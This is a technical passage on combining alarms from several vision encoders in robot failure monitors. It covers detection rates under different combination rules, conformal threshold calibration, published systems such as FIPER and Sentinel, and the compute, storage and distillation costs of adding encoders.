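Models with different encoders sometimes share a fault in the processing that follows the encoder. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes 11 test questions on which three separately trained vision-language models confidently gave the same wrong answer, although their vision encoders had registered the relevant part of the image. The researchers selected these cases because all three models failed, so the number doesn't show how common the problem is. But two monitors with different encoders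 could fail in a similar way if both use the same kind of alarm.

Footage without hazards can leave the same blind spot in every part of a monitor that trains on it. If a robot's logs show only clear doorways, training on them doesn't reward a fine-tuned encoder or a predictor for representing cables, whatever the objective. The builder can add footage of staged cables, but has to keep some of it out of training, filmed in doorways new to both encoders, to test whether they still miss the same cables.

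## Combining several encoders into one alarm

A robot either stops or drives on, so a monitor with several encoders has to turn several scores into one decision. If only one encoder keeps information about the cable, only that encoder's score will rise. Whether the robot stops then depends on the rule that combines the scores.

Suppose each encoder has its own monitor, which gives every episode a score, such as the highest prediction error during the approach. There are five common rules:

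- Any fires: each score has its own threshold, and the robot stops if any score passes.
- All fire: the robot stops only if every score passes its threshold.
- Average: the robot stops if the mean of the scores is high.
- Disagreement: the robot stops if the scores are far apart.
- Joined latents: one detector reads all the latents as a single long list and produces one score.

### A worked example

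A rule that fires more often will also detect more hazards, so rules should be compared at the same false-alarm rate, here 1% of safe episodes. Assume that in safe episodes the encoders' scores are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A hazard adds 3 to the score of any encoder that keeps it and leaves the other scores unchanged.

A single encoder that keeps the hazard needs a threshold of 2.33 to stay within the false-alarm budget. It detects Φ(3 − 2.33) = 75% of hazards, where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. A blind encoder, one that discards the hazard, detects 1%, which is its false-alarm rate.

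Now put the two encoders together:

- Under "any fires", each monitor gets half the budget, so each threshold rises to 2.58. The encoder that keeps the hazard fires 66% of the time, and the blind encoder's chance alarms bring the total to 67%.
- Under "average", the hazard raises the mean by only 1.5. The mean of two scores has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the shift is 2.12 standard deviations instead of 3, and detection is Φ(2.12 − 2.33) = 42%.
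- Under "all fire", each monitor can fire in 10% of safe episodes, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The blind encoder still fires in only 10% of hazardous episodes, so the pair can't detect more than 10%.

The table gives the detection rates for these and other cases. Disagreement here means the variance of the scores. The table also includes Fisher's method, which multiplies the scores' p-values and raises an alarm when the product is small. A score's p-value is the share of safe episodes that score at least as high.

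| Rule | Two encoders, one keeps the hazard | Five encoders, one keeps the hazard | Two encoders, both keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fires | 67% | 55% | 89% |
| Fisher's method | 62% | 40% | 97% |
| Average | 42% | 16% | 97% |
| Disagreement | 32% | 32% | 1% |
| All fire | 10% | 3% | 92% |

"Any fires" is the best of these rules when one encoder keeps the hazard and the second worst when both do. With equal thresholds, it is the same as acting on the smallest p-value. According to *TFisher Tests* (2018), the smallest p-value works best when very few of the measurements contain a signal, and Fisher's method works best when nearly all do. Averaging normal scores is equivalent to Stouffer's method, in which, as *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (2017) shows, an extremely alarming p-value and an extremely reassuring one cancel out. The disagreement rule instead misses a hazard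 that raises every score equally, because the gaps between the scores don't change.

Monitoring with several encoders is meant to catch hazards that only one encoder keeps, so the combined alarm needs to go off when any one encoder's alarm does ("any fires"), or follow a rule close to that. Suppose each of five encoders keeps a different fifth of the hazards. A monitor using just one of them, picked at random, would detect about 16% of hazards. Averaging all five would also detect about 16%, for five times the work, while "any fires" would detect 55%.

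### What a useless encoder costs in detection

Under the "any fires" rule, every added encoder uses part of the false-alarm budget, whether or not it helps. If only one encoder keeps the hazard, detection falls from 75% with that encoder alone to 67% with two encoders, 62% with three, 55% with five and 47% with ten. The loss is gradual, but it is a reason not to add encoders just in case.

The example also shows how much a second encoder must contribute to improve detection. Suppose each hazard is visible to only one of two encoders, with most visible to A and the rest to B. The pair detects 67% of all hazards. A alone detects 75% of the hazards visible to it and 1% of the others, so the pair detects more than A alone only if more than about 11% of hazards are visible to B.

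The builder can split the budget unequally. If A gets 0.9% and B gets 0.1%, the pair detects 74% of the hazards that A keeps, one percentage point less than A would alone, and 47% of those that only B keeps. An encoder whose value is uncertain can therefore be included with a small share of the budget, at little loss to what the other encoder detects.

Thresholds need adjusting when encoders are added, because each encoder brings its own false alarms. *Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models* points out that m independent detectors, each with a false-alarm rate of α, have a combined rate of 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ, which is 23% for five detectors at 5%. The paper instead sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and raises an alarm if, for any k, the k-th smallest is at most k/m of the false-alarm budget. With two encoders and a 1% budget, the monitor raises an alarm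 if one p-value is at most 0.5% or both are at most 1%. This raises detection by less than a percentage point in the worked example, but it helps more when several encoders respond weakly to the same hazard.

The method worked well on photographs. With the false-alarm rate capped at 5%, it missed 3.83% of foreign images on a benchmark built on CIFAR-10, compared with 11.07% for the best earlier method. On a harder benchmark built on ImageNet, it missed 28.10%, compared with 38.47%. Some foreign images were detected by only one model, and an average across models could have missed them.

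Real encoders' scores often rise and fall together in safe episodes too, for example when the light changes. Their false alarms then overlap, so the "any fires" rule uses less of the false-alarm budget than the calculation assumes. In simulations in *Truncated Cauchy Combination Test* (2025), a smallest-p-value rule with a 5% budget had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% when the correlation between scores was 0.6. With a 1% budget the rate was 0.73%, so less of the budget goes unused when it is strict. A builder can use the remaining budget by setting the thresholds from recorded episodes.

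### Setting thresholds from safe episodes

Real scores rarely follow a known distribution. Conformal calibration avoids the need for one by setting the threshold from n recorded safe episodes that the monitor did not train on:

1. Find the highest score in each episode.
2. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest.
3. For a budget δ, use the score in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the threshold.

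If a new safe episode comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks among theirs. It therefore passes the threshold with probability at most δ, whatever the distribution of scores. With 99 episodes and a 1% budget, the threshold is the highest recorded score, and a new safe episode has a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding it.

Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 1% requires at least 99 safe episodes for calibration. If five encoders have separate thresholds, each limited to 0.2%, they need at least 499. The builder can avoid this increase by putting the encoders' scores on a common scale, using other safe episodes, and then calibrating the highest of the five as a single score. This requires only 99 calibration episodes, and the guarantee holds however the scores are correlated.

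The guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets the builder might have recorded. With 99 episodes and a 1% budget, the threshold from any one set has a 14% chance of giving a false-alarm rate above 2%.

It also covers only conditions like those in the recordings. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) tested several monitors on simulated robots that close a box. One monitor compared CLIP latents with those from successful runs. It let through 95% of successful runs with familiar boxes, as intended. When the boxes' size and shape changed, it flagged every run, including the successful ones. Under "any fires", a single encoder like this would stop the robot on every run with the changed boxes.

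Most importantly, conformal calibration on safe episodes doesn't measure how many hazards the monitor detects. A monitor whose encoder discards every cable can meet a 1% limit on false alarms and detect only 1% of cables, which is no better than raising alarms at random. Agia's team note that a guarantee on detection would need failed runs as well as successful ones. For a monitor with several encoders, the failed runs would come from the staged hazards in the joint-miss tests.

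### A robot that waits for two warnings

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, compared the "all fire" and "any fires" alarm rules on robots. Their system, FIPER, computes two scores to monitor a policy, a network that turns camera images into planned movements.

FIPER's novelty score uses the latent from the policy's own encoder. Two small networks take this latent as input. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained on successful runs to copy the first one's output. The copy is less accurate for unfamiliar latents, so the distance between the two outputs measures novelty. The uncertainty score is the entropy of many plans sampled from the policy for the same image. FIPER uses entropy rather than variance so that a clear choice between passing an obstacle on the left or the right doesn't count as uncertainty. It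 adds up each score over a short window and predicts a failure only if both totals are above their thresholds.

The team tested three simulated and two real tasks, calibrating on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. The results below are averages over the five tasks and over false-alarm budgets from 1% to 10%. A constant threshold is a conformal threshold on a run's highest score. A time-varying threshold is a separate cut-off for each moment of the run, and the conformal guarantee doesn't apply to it.

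| Rule and threshold | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Average alarm time, as a share of the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fire, constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| All fire, time-varying | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Any fires, constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Any fires, time-varying | 100% | 95% | 2% |

With the same kind of threshold, "any fires" always flags more runs, both successful and failed, than "all fire", so comparing the two rules that way mostly compares their false-alarm rates. The two middle rows give a fairer comparison because their detection rates are almost equal. In those rows, "all fire" stopped 35% of successful runs and "any fires" stopped 57%, though "any fires" gave its warnings earlier. Römer and colleagues made "all fire" the default and recommend "any fires" when a failure could injure someone or damage costly equipment.

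This result is consistent with the worked example because most failures in these tests produced both unfamiliar images and uncertain plans. That matches the table's last column, where both encoders keep the hazard and "all fire" does slightly better than "any fires".

Even the most cautious version stopped 13% of successful runs, although the false-alarm budgets averaged 5.5%. A likely reason is that the test runs included successes with changed objects, which the false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover. Ten calibration runs are also too few for a strict budget, because the lowest rate they can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

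FIPER's two scores do not protect against hazards that the policy's encoder discards. If that encoder discards the cable, neither the novelty score nor the plans will change. A builder could add a monitor with another encoder, but under "all fire" its warning would not raise the alarm, because the two original scores would stay low.

### Robots that stop at one warning

In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) instead combined two parts so that an alarm from either is enough. One estimates the risk of failure from the current image, and the other predicts the risk after the robot's next planned movements. With OpenVLA, a policy that follows written instructions, the combined monitor's balanced accuracy was 77.0%, barely above the 76.4% of the better part alone. The larger gain was in speed. The first alarm came after 33% of the run on average, compared with 41%, counting a missed failure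 as 100%.

FIPER scored 80.8% in the same test, but its average first alarm came after 81% of the run. Requiring two warnings made FIPER slightly more accurate and probably much slower to raise an alarm, although the two systems also differ in training, since only ReAP trains on failed runs. Both parts of ReAP also use the same frozen DINOv2 features, so both miss any hazard those features leave out.

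Agia and colleagues' Sentinel system has a more independent second detector. Its main detector adds up the differences between each new plan and the previous one over the steps they share. This catches erratic behaviour quickly but misses a robot that steadily does the wrong thing. The second detector sends video of the run to a vision-language model, such as GPT-4o, and asks whether the robot is still making progress. That model has its own image encoder, so it could detect something that the policy's encoder discarded. Execution stops if either detector raises a warning.

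Overall, Sentinel found 18% more failures than either detector alone. In tests where the robot mostly failed in a steady way, the plan detector flagged 44% of failures, while the combination flagged 93% and increased the false-alarm rate by 7%. The table shows two other tests. The chair test had ten successful and ten failed runs, so one run changes its figures by 10 percentage points.

| Test | Plan consistency | Vision-language model | Either |
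|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated box, failed runs flagged | 99% | 77% | 100% |
| Simulated box, successful runs flagged | 6% | 9% | 13% |
| Real chair, failed runs flagged | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Real chair, successful runs flagged | 10% | 0% | 10% |

On the chair task, the detectors missed different runs and the combination was clearly better. On the box task, the plan detector already caught nearly everything. Adding the vision-language model raised detection by one point and more than doubled the false alarms, much as a useless encoder does in the worked example. A builder can't easily reduce those false alarms, because the model outputs only "ok" or "failure" and has no threshold to raise. It also took 14 seconds on average to respond, far too long to stop a robot at the doorway.

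The most recent reviews still treat the rule for combining detectors as an open problem. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, concludes that no single monitoring method detects every failure. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) warns that stopping when either detector gives a warning may increase false alarms, and lists better ways of combining detectors as future work.

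### Noisy-OR

Noisy-OR is a softer version of "any fires". If two monitors give probabilities of danger p₁ and p₂, it combines them as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

which is high if either probability is high. The name can mislead, because the effect depends on what the probabilities describe. Park, Seo and Kim (2025), in *Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks*, apply the formula to the probability that an image is normal. An image then counts as normal if either network finds it normal, and the anomaly score becomes a product:

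A = σ(L₁) × σ(L₂), where σ(L) = eᴸ/(1 + eᴸ).

L₁ and L₂ are the errors of two student networks whose teacher is a frozen DINOv2. One student reproduces a summary of the whole image and is better at spotting the wrong kind of object. The other rebuilds the features of each patch and is better at spotting small defects.

A product is a soft form of "all fire", but this one is mild because the errors are never negative. σ(L) is therefore at least one half, so a student with zero error can at most halve the score. When both errors are small, A is approximately 1/4 + (L₁ + L₂)/8, which ranks images in the same order as a plain sum. The team's results fit this. The table gives the AUC in percent for each student and for the two ways of combining them.

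| Images | Summary student | Patch student | Sum | Noisy-OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory defects (MVTec-AD) | 96.6 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Factory defects and logical errors (MVTec-LOCO) | 79.2 | 82.5 | 85.7 | 86.1 |
| Unfamiliar objects (CIFAR-10) | 97.7 | 71.0 | 97.9 | 97.8 |

The pair was at least as good as the better student on every set, and clearly better on the set that mixes two kinds of fault. The patch student did poorly on CIFAR-10 but didn't worsen the sum's results, whereas averaging with a blind encoder does worsen results in the worked example. This is possibly because the patch student's errors vary less there, and the score with the larger spread has more influence on a sum. But a builder can't count on the more useful score having the larger spread. Both students also depend on the same DINOv2, so the result supports combining different detectors more than combining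 different encoders.

### Hazards visible only from two latents together

The "any fires" rule fails when no single encoder keeps enough information to recognise the danger. In a workshop with a cutting machine, for example, one encoder might keep where people stand but lose whether the machine is on, while another keeps the machine's state but loses the people. Normally, people stand beside the machine to clean it when it is off and stay away when it is on, so neither encoder alone can distinguish these safe situations from someone standing beside the machine while it is running.

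| | Machine off | Machine on |
|---|---|---|
| Person away | Safe | Safe and common |
| Person beside it | Safe and common | Dangerous |

Suppose half of the safe episodes have a person beside a stopped machine and the other half have a running machine with nobody near it. In the dangerous scene, a person stands beside a running machine, and each latent looks ordinary on its own. An alarm for a person beside the machine would also fire in half of the safe episodes, and so would an alarm for a running machine. Averaging the two latents' novelty scores doesn't help, because neither score rises.

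The chain rule from earlier shows how much information the separate alarms lose. In a test set where half the scenes are dangerous, each latent alone provides 0.31 bits about the danger, but the two together provide the full 1 bit. A detector that reads the joined latents can learn from safe episodes that the machine never runs while a person is beside it.

If the builder knows about this danger in advance, two probes are enough, one for "person beside the machine" and one for "machine on". The robot stops only when both fire, because neither fact is dangerous alone. Another option is to train a small network on safe episodes to predict the machine's state from the latent that retains information about people. The monitor raises an alarm when the network predicts "off" but the other encoder's latent indicates "on", which is a more useful disagreement than the gap between two scores.

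A linear detector can handle the cutting machine. It counts one point for the person and one for the running machine, and triggers when the total reaches two. Monitoring two conveyor belts that must either both run or both stand still takes a nonlinear detector, such as a small neural network, because no weighted sum separates the matching states from the mismatched ones.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear alarm trained on labelled successes and failures, using features from two parts of a robot policy, one that processes images and instructions and one that produces actions. The team broke each part's activity into features with recognisable meanings, such as "the gripper is about to close", and recorded how long each feature stayed on. In simulation, the alarm caught 99% of failures and flagged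 3% of successful runs, compared with 95% and 6% for an alarm trained on the raw activity. Both parts belong to the same policy, so the study tests combining features but not combining separate encoders.

Results on a real robot were much weaker, partly because the operator stopped failing attempts so soon that the recordings contained little of each failure. In a cup-stacking task, the best version caught every failure on the second cup but none on the first, because attempts that failed on the first cup ended before reaching any state the alarm had learned. A joined detector trained with labels can learn which encoder to rely on for each known hazard, but it may miss a new hazard.

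Without labels, a detector that reads all the encoders together has to learn which combinations of their outputs are normal. If each of five encoders distinguishes ten ordinary situations, there are 100,000 possible combinations, and a log of safe trips will contain few of them, so many harmless new combinations will look suspicious. A long joined latent can also hide a small shift, as it did for the prediction-error alarm, and joint training can leave one encoder almost unused.

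A sensible design therefore keeps a separate alarm for each encoder and adds the joined detector as another, with its own share of the budget. With two encoders and equal shares, each of the three alarms gets a third of 1%. The detection rate for a hazard that only one encoder keeps falls from 67% to 62%, but the monitor gains a chance of stopping the robot when someone is standing beside the running machine.

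## What the extra encoders cost

An encoder with its own alarm needs computation on every frame, a predictor, memory and a set of calibration trips. These requirements don't increase together. For example, a larger encoder can need several times as much computation while hardly changing the resources needed for training or calibration.

### Computation and delay

*Let LiDAR Decide Where to Look* (Zhang, Zhao and Laganière, 2026) gives computation figures for a car with six cameras. For each frame, which here means one image from every camera, the small DINOv2 encoder divides the images into 3,456 patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. This takes 185 GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations). The world model and planner take another 248 GFLOPs.

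Suppose the builder adds a ViT-Large, a transformer with about 304 million parameters. *SiNGER* (2025) lists 123.1 GFLOPs per image for ViT-Large and 9.2 for ViT-Small, a ratio of about 13. Multiplying 185 by this ratio gives about 2,500.

| Part | GFLOPs per frame | Trillion operations per second, at 10 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 185 | 1.9 |
| World model and planner | 248 | 2.5 |
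| Second encoder, ViT-Large | about 2,500 | 25 |
| Total | about 2,900 | 29 |

With the second encoder, the whole system needs almost seven times as much computation, which would total 87 trillion operations per second at 30 frames a second. By comparison, *DecQ*'s queries, which read detail from an encoder that is already running, add 3.9% to the computation.

Judging by operation count alone, the ViT-Large would take about 50 milliseconds per frame on a processor that sustains 50 trillion operations per second. A car at 15 metres per second travels 75 centimetres in that time. Operation counts are a poor guide to delay, though, partly because small encoders often leave most of a processor idle. In *FOVI* (2026), a large DINOv3 needed 28 times the computation of a small one but took only 6.7 times as long on the same graphics card. *Lightweight Distillation of SAM 3 and DINOv3 for Edge-Deployable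 Individual-Level Livestock Monitoring* (2026) reports that the smallest DINOv3 took 7.99 milliseconds to process one image on an NVIDIA A10, which is about 1% of the card's rated speed. The builder therefore has to time each encoder on the robot's own processor, with everything else running.

The frame rate and score averaging may cause more delay than the encoder. At 10 frames a second, up to 100 milliseconds can pass before a hazard appears in a frame, and a monitor that averages its scores over a second can take several hundred milliseconds more to reach its threshold.

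### Memory, training and calibration

Memory is rarely the obstacle to adding encoders. The smallest DINOv3 takes up 41 MB with 16-bit weights, and a ViT-Large would take up about 600 MB. The exception is a very large encoder such as the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3, which needs about 13 GB at the same precision.

Training a predictor also takes little compute if the encoder stays frozen, because the builder can compute the latents once and reuse them. Zhang and colleagues trained their world model and planner, which total about 10 million parameters, in about 40 minutes on one RTX 4090. Storing the latents of their 28,000 training frames would take about 74 GB for the small DINOv2 and 200 GB for a ViT-Large.

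Calibration takes time on the robot. Setting five separate thresholds at a 1% false-alarm budget requires 499 safe episodes, or about 42 hours of driving at five minutes a trip. A single shared threshold requires 99 episodes, or about 8 hours. The joint-miss test described earlier requires at least 1,197 staged hazards, or about 100 hours of work at five minutes each. For a small fleet, that labour could easily cost more than the processor.

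Adding another encoder takes much less work if the original video has been kept, because the new encoder can process the old trips without anyone driving them again. It can also process the staged hazards, as long as nobody used them to choose or train it.

### Storing the video

One hour of uncompressed 1080p video at 30 frames a second takes

1,920 × 1,080 pixels × 3 bytes × 30 frames × 3,600 seconds ≈ 672 GB.

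Six cameras produce about 4 TB an hour. Lossless compression keeps every pixel value and might halve this, depending on how noisy the images are. Ordinary lossy compression at 10 megabits per second cuts each camera's output to 4.5 GB an hour, about 150 times less.

At that rate, each pixel gets an average of 0.16 bits instead of the original 24. Video compression achieves this by storing colour at a lower resolution, describing most frames as changes to earlier ones, and rounding away faint, fine detail, such as a grey cable against a grey wall. A lossy codec therefore acts as another encoder with its own invariances, so the builder should compress the paired scenes and check that the cable is still visible before relying on the recordings.

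The rolling buffer suggested earlier can stay uncompressed, since five minutes take only 56 GB per camera. The robot can keep compressed video of everything else.

### Thirty-one combinations of five encoders

The best evidence on how many encoders are worth using comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *Cambrian-1* (2024) found that benchmark scores rose steadily as its team added encoders. Later work is less encouraging. In *Beyond Encoder Accumulation* (2026), Ding, Xie and colleagues retrained a five-encoder model with each of the 31 possible subsets of its encoders, which took about 20,000 GPU-hours, and scored each version on 16 benchmarks.

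| Encoders | Average score | Parameters in the encoders | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 61.30 | 846 million | 205 ms |
| ConvNeXt and CLIP | 62.28 | 1,150 million | 213 ms |
| ConvNeXt and EVA-02 | 61.77 | 1,150 million | 267 ms |
| ConvNeXt, CLIP and Pix2Struct | 62.26 | 1,663 million | 300 ms |
| All five (with EVA-02 and SAM) | 62.54 | 2,274 million | 428 ms |

ConvNeXt and CLIP together scored within 0.3 points of all five encoders and took half the time. Adding CLIP to ConvNeXt worked better than adding EVA-02, although EVA-02 scored higher alone (57.32 against 54.34). The two pairs have the same number of parameters, but CLIP added 8 milliseconds and EVA-02 added 62, probably because CLIP takes a 448-pixel image and EVA-02 a 1,024-pixel one.

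The team trained each subset only once, so the half-point gap between the two pairs could be chance. The evidence that scores level off after two encoders is more convincing, since the best sets of three and four both scored slightly below the best pair.

Ding and colleagues describe each encoder e with two measures:

- Capacity(e) = score of e alone / score of all five
- Necessity(e) = score of all five − score of the other four.

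An encoder with high Capacity and low Necessity works well alone, but the others can largely replace it. The last column below shows the gain from adding each encoder to ConvNeXt, calculated from the team's scores.

| Encoder | Capacity | Necessity (points) | Gain when added to ConvNeXt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.980 | 2.44 | – |
| EVA-02 | 0.917 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| CLIP | 0.869 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
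| Pix2Struct | 0.840 | 1.02 | 0.20 |
| SAM | 0.706 | 0.32 | 0.11 |

CLIP ranks third on Capacity and fourth on Necessity, so neither measure singles it out. Its Necessity is low because three encoders besides ConvNeXt can compensate for its absence. Someone choosing a second encoder needs the last column, which has the same role as I(H; Z₂ | Z₁) in the chain rule. Ding and colleagues attribute CLIP's result to its features becoming more varied when it trained alongside other encoders, an explanation they offer only for these five encoders.

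Replacing encoders' outputs with zeros in a finished model takes less compute than retraining the model with every subset of encoders, but it exaggerates what a builder would lose by leaving those encoders out. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders*, zeroed every encoder except EVA-02, and the score for reading text and charts fell by 84%. In Ding's experiment, a model trained from the start with EVA-02 alone scored only 22% below the full model on the same kind of task. Zeroing does show how much a jointly trained system's performance would drop if encoders failed in service.

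### Why an average can undervalue an encoder

All these scores are averages over ordinary questions, and even among those, results differ across the four groups of benchmarks. On text and charts, ConvNeXt and CLIP together scored 67.25, and all five encoders scored 66.97. On visual detail and spatial layout, the score rose from 61.50 with the pair to 62.62 with all five, so the extra encoders still seemed to help there. Ding and colleagues conclude that the most demanding group of tasks should determine the number of encoders.

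A hazard can be far narrower than a group of benchmarks. Suppose cables in front of glass are 2% of all hazards, and removing encoder B cuts their detection rate from 95% to 20%. B's Necessity is 75 points for these cables but only 1.5 points over all hazards, so B may seem not worth running.

Both measures can be used for a monitor if the builder replaces the benchmark score with the share of each hazard type detected within the false-alarm budget. If each frozen encoder has its own alarm, calculating the measures takes far less than 20,000 GPU-hours, because the builder can run each encoder once on the test episodes and save the scores. The builder then uses those scores to recalculate the thresholds and detection rates for all 31 combinations. A detector that reads the joined latents, however, has to be retrained for each combination.

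### Several encoders distilled into one

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of others, its teachers. With several teachers, the student has a small output network for each, and the training loss is a weighted sum of its errors in matching them. After training, the robot runs only the student.

*C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues, 2026) presents student models distilled from SigLIP2, the largest DINOv3 model, and SAM3, which outlines whatever a phrase describes. The larger student has 631 million parameters, about 8% of the combined size of the SigLIP2 and DINOv3 teachers. It outperformed both of those teachers at matching corresponding points on different objects, and scored 55.2 on a standard test of labelling every part of a scene, compared with 55.9 for DINOv3. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its largest model can be distilled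 into smaller ones with little or no loss of quality.

The C-RADIOv4 report also gives less reassuring results from a test of how well SAM3 found and outlined objects when the student replaced its image encoder.

| Test images | SAM3's own encoder | C-RADIOv4 student | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly natural photographs | 47.3 | 45.9 | −3% |
| Crowded scenes | 61.1 | 57.4 | −6% |
| Types of food | 53.4 | 40.9 | −23% |
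| Types of sports equipment | 65.5 | 46.5 | −29% |
| Common subjects from Wikipedia | 42.5 | 27.3 | −36% |

The student was nearly as good on ordinary photographs but much worse on more specialised categories, so a good result on common images is weak evidence of performance on unusual ones. The table doesn't prove that the student's features lack the information, because part of the loss may come from SAM3's decoder, which had been trained with a different encoder.

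This is unsurprising because the loss averages over patches and images, so a detail that occupies three patches in a rare scene contributes almost nothing to it. A whole teacher can also contribute too little. SigLIP2's summary features vary much less in direction than DINOv3's, so Ranzinger and colleagues had to rescale the loss to stop DINOv3 from dominating it. Later training can also shift the balance between teachers. *RADIO1D* (2026) found that the student's features resembled DINOv3's at first and SigLIP2's after fine-tuning in a vision-language model.

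Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that this is a general fault in how researchers evaluate distillation. A student can match its teacher's main score while losing some of the teacher's invariances, calibration or accuracy on rare cases. In one study Wang cites, the behaviour of distilled code models differed from that of their teachers by up to 62%, which accuracy tests did not reveal.

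Distillation also creates a problem for monitoring. If the student drops the cable, every alarm that reads the student misses it, even if the teachers would have kept it. The system then has a single blind spot instead of several partly separate ones, though it may be a small one. In Liu, Zhang and colleagues' *ALPS* (2026), the positions of objects in a robot's workspace could be read from an earlier C-RADIO student about as accurately as from DINOv3. The study's own encoder, trained from scratch on language, pixel reconstruction and matching points between views, did slightly better and kept more pixel detail. Encoders like these are good candidates for the agent's main encoder, but a separate encoder still has to check them.

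A distilled encoder is also harder to extend. A separate encoder can be added without changing the existing ones, but if a new hazard calls for another teacher, the builder of a distilled encoder usually has to go back to the earlier teachers or run another round of joint training. *GRAFT* (2026) tries to remove this limitation. Before replacing several encoders with a student, the builder can run the paired scenes through the teachers and the student, then count the hazards that at least one teacher separates but the student does not.

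### Running the second encoder only some of the time

A cascade also saves compute by running the second encoder only when the first monitor is uncertain. This works for hazards that the first encoder represents weakly, but not for those it discards.

Suppose the second encoder runs only when the first monitor's score exceeds 90% of its scores for safe doorways. A cable that the first encoder discards doesn't change this score, so the second encoder will run at only about 10% of doorways with such cables, the same rate as at clear ones. This cascade saves 90% of the second encoder's computation but loses 90% of its benefit. A router that picks an encoder for each image has the same weakness if it reads only the first encoder's latent.

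Random checks at the same rate do much better than a cascade, because a robot records many frames during each approach to a doorway. If the doorway is in view for three seconds at 10 frames a second, and each of the 30 frames has a 10% chance of being checked by the second encoder, at least one check happens in 96% of approaches. In a cascade, the first monitor's score may hardly change during the approach, so the second encoder tends to run on nearly all 30 frames or on none.

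A fixed schedule is better still when the aim is to guarantee a check in time. Suppose a hazard becomes visible at distance d, the vehicle moves at speed v and brakes at rate a, and the second encoder takes time t to respond. The longest safe interval between checks is

T = d/v − v/(2a) − t.

If a car travelling at 15 metres per second first sees a hazard 30 metres away and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, an encoder delay of 0.05 seconds makes the interval T 0.7 seconds. Running the ViT-Large once per interval takes an average of 3.5 trillion operations per second instead of 25 trillion. For the robot at the doorway, which moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, T is about 2.5 seconds.

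Random checks at the car's average rate would come too late for 34% of hazards. Random timing helps mainly when something periodic, such as a flashing light, might synchronize with the check schedule.

The formula assumes that one check is enough to detect a hazard. If each check detects 80% of hazards and the misses are independent, two checks detect 96%, but this requires halving the interval to 0.35 seconds. More checks don't help with a hazard that the second encoder discards. Scheduling doesn't save memory, and the processor still has to be fast enough to finish each check on time.

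### Letting lidar choose where to look

A signal from outside the first encoder, such as a map that marks every doorway, can start the heavier computation without sharing that encoder's blind spot. GATS-WM, a system built by Zhang and colleagues, uses lidar and radar to choose which parts of each camera image to encode.

The method projects the lidar and radar points onto the images before any encoding. It then scores each patch using measurements such as height above the ground, distance, movement and closeness to the car's expected path. About 55% of the patch budget goes to possible obstacles, 30% to the road surface and 15% to a reserve for things like traffic lights, which may have no useful lidar points. The encoder processes only the chosen patches. With a quarter of the patches, the whole system takes 66 GFLOPs per frame instead of 433, and with a tenth it takes 24.

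To test this on dangerous scenes, the team collected 739 cases in which the human driver braked hard or swerved. In each case, they identified the vehicle closest to the car's path and checked whether at least one chosen patch fell on it.

| How the system chooses patches | Hazardous vehicles covered, 25% of patches | Hazardous vehicles covered, 10% of patches |
|---|---|---|
| GATS-WM | 95.8% | 86.3% |
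| DINOv2's own attention | 93.9% | 84.7% |
| At random | 81.5% | 60.2% |
| Learned selector | 70.0% | 16.5% |
| Lidar distance alone | 22.1% | 10.7% |

Using every patch covered 96.8%. The learned selector did worse than chance, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the rarity of such vehicles in its training data. DINOv2's attention did almost as well as GATS-WM, but obtaining it requires encoding the whole image, so it can't save that computation. Choosing the nearest lidar points (last row) mostly selects the wrong things, so an outside signal isn't enough by itself.

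The monitor needs a patch on a vehicle to notice it, but having one doesn't guarantee an alarm, and the study didn't measure alarms. Vehicles are also large and reflect lidar well, whereas a thin cable may fall between the beams. The cable's patches would then be processed only if they were included in the small reserve. If two encoders process only the patches that lidar selects, both will miss any hazard outside those patches. The builder could avoid this by using lidar to choose the second encoder's patches on most frames and running that encoder on the full image at scheduled intervals.

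Skipping patches also changes the encoder. GATS-WM needed six extra rounds of training to work with partial images. Afterwards, its features had a cosine similarity of 0.87 to the original ones, so any probe results from the original encoder would need repeating.

### Spending the same budget elsewhere

A second encoder competes for money and computation with other repairs, some of which may suit a particular hazard better.

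| Purchase | Main cost | Helps when | Does not help when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second encoder | Computation on every check, calibration | The camera recorded the hazard and the first encoder lost it | Both encoders lose it |
| Higher resolution | Computation, which rises about fivefold when width and height double | The hazard is too small in the shrunken frame | The encoder ignores it at any size |
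| Another sensor | Hardware, mounting and upkeep | The camera image doesn't contain the hazard | The new sensor misses it too |
| Hazard labels for the first encoder | Staging, labelling and retraining | The hazard is known | Nobody thought to label it |

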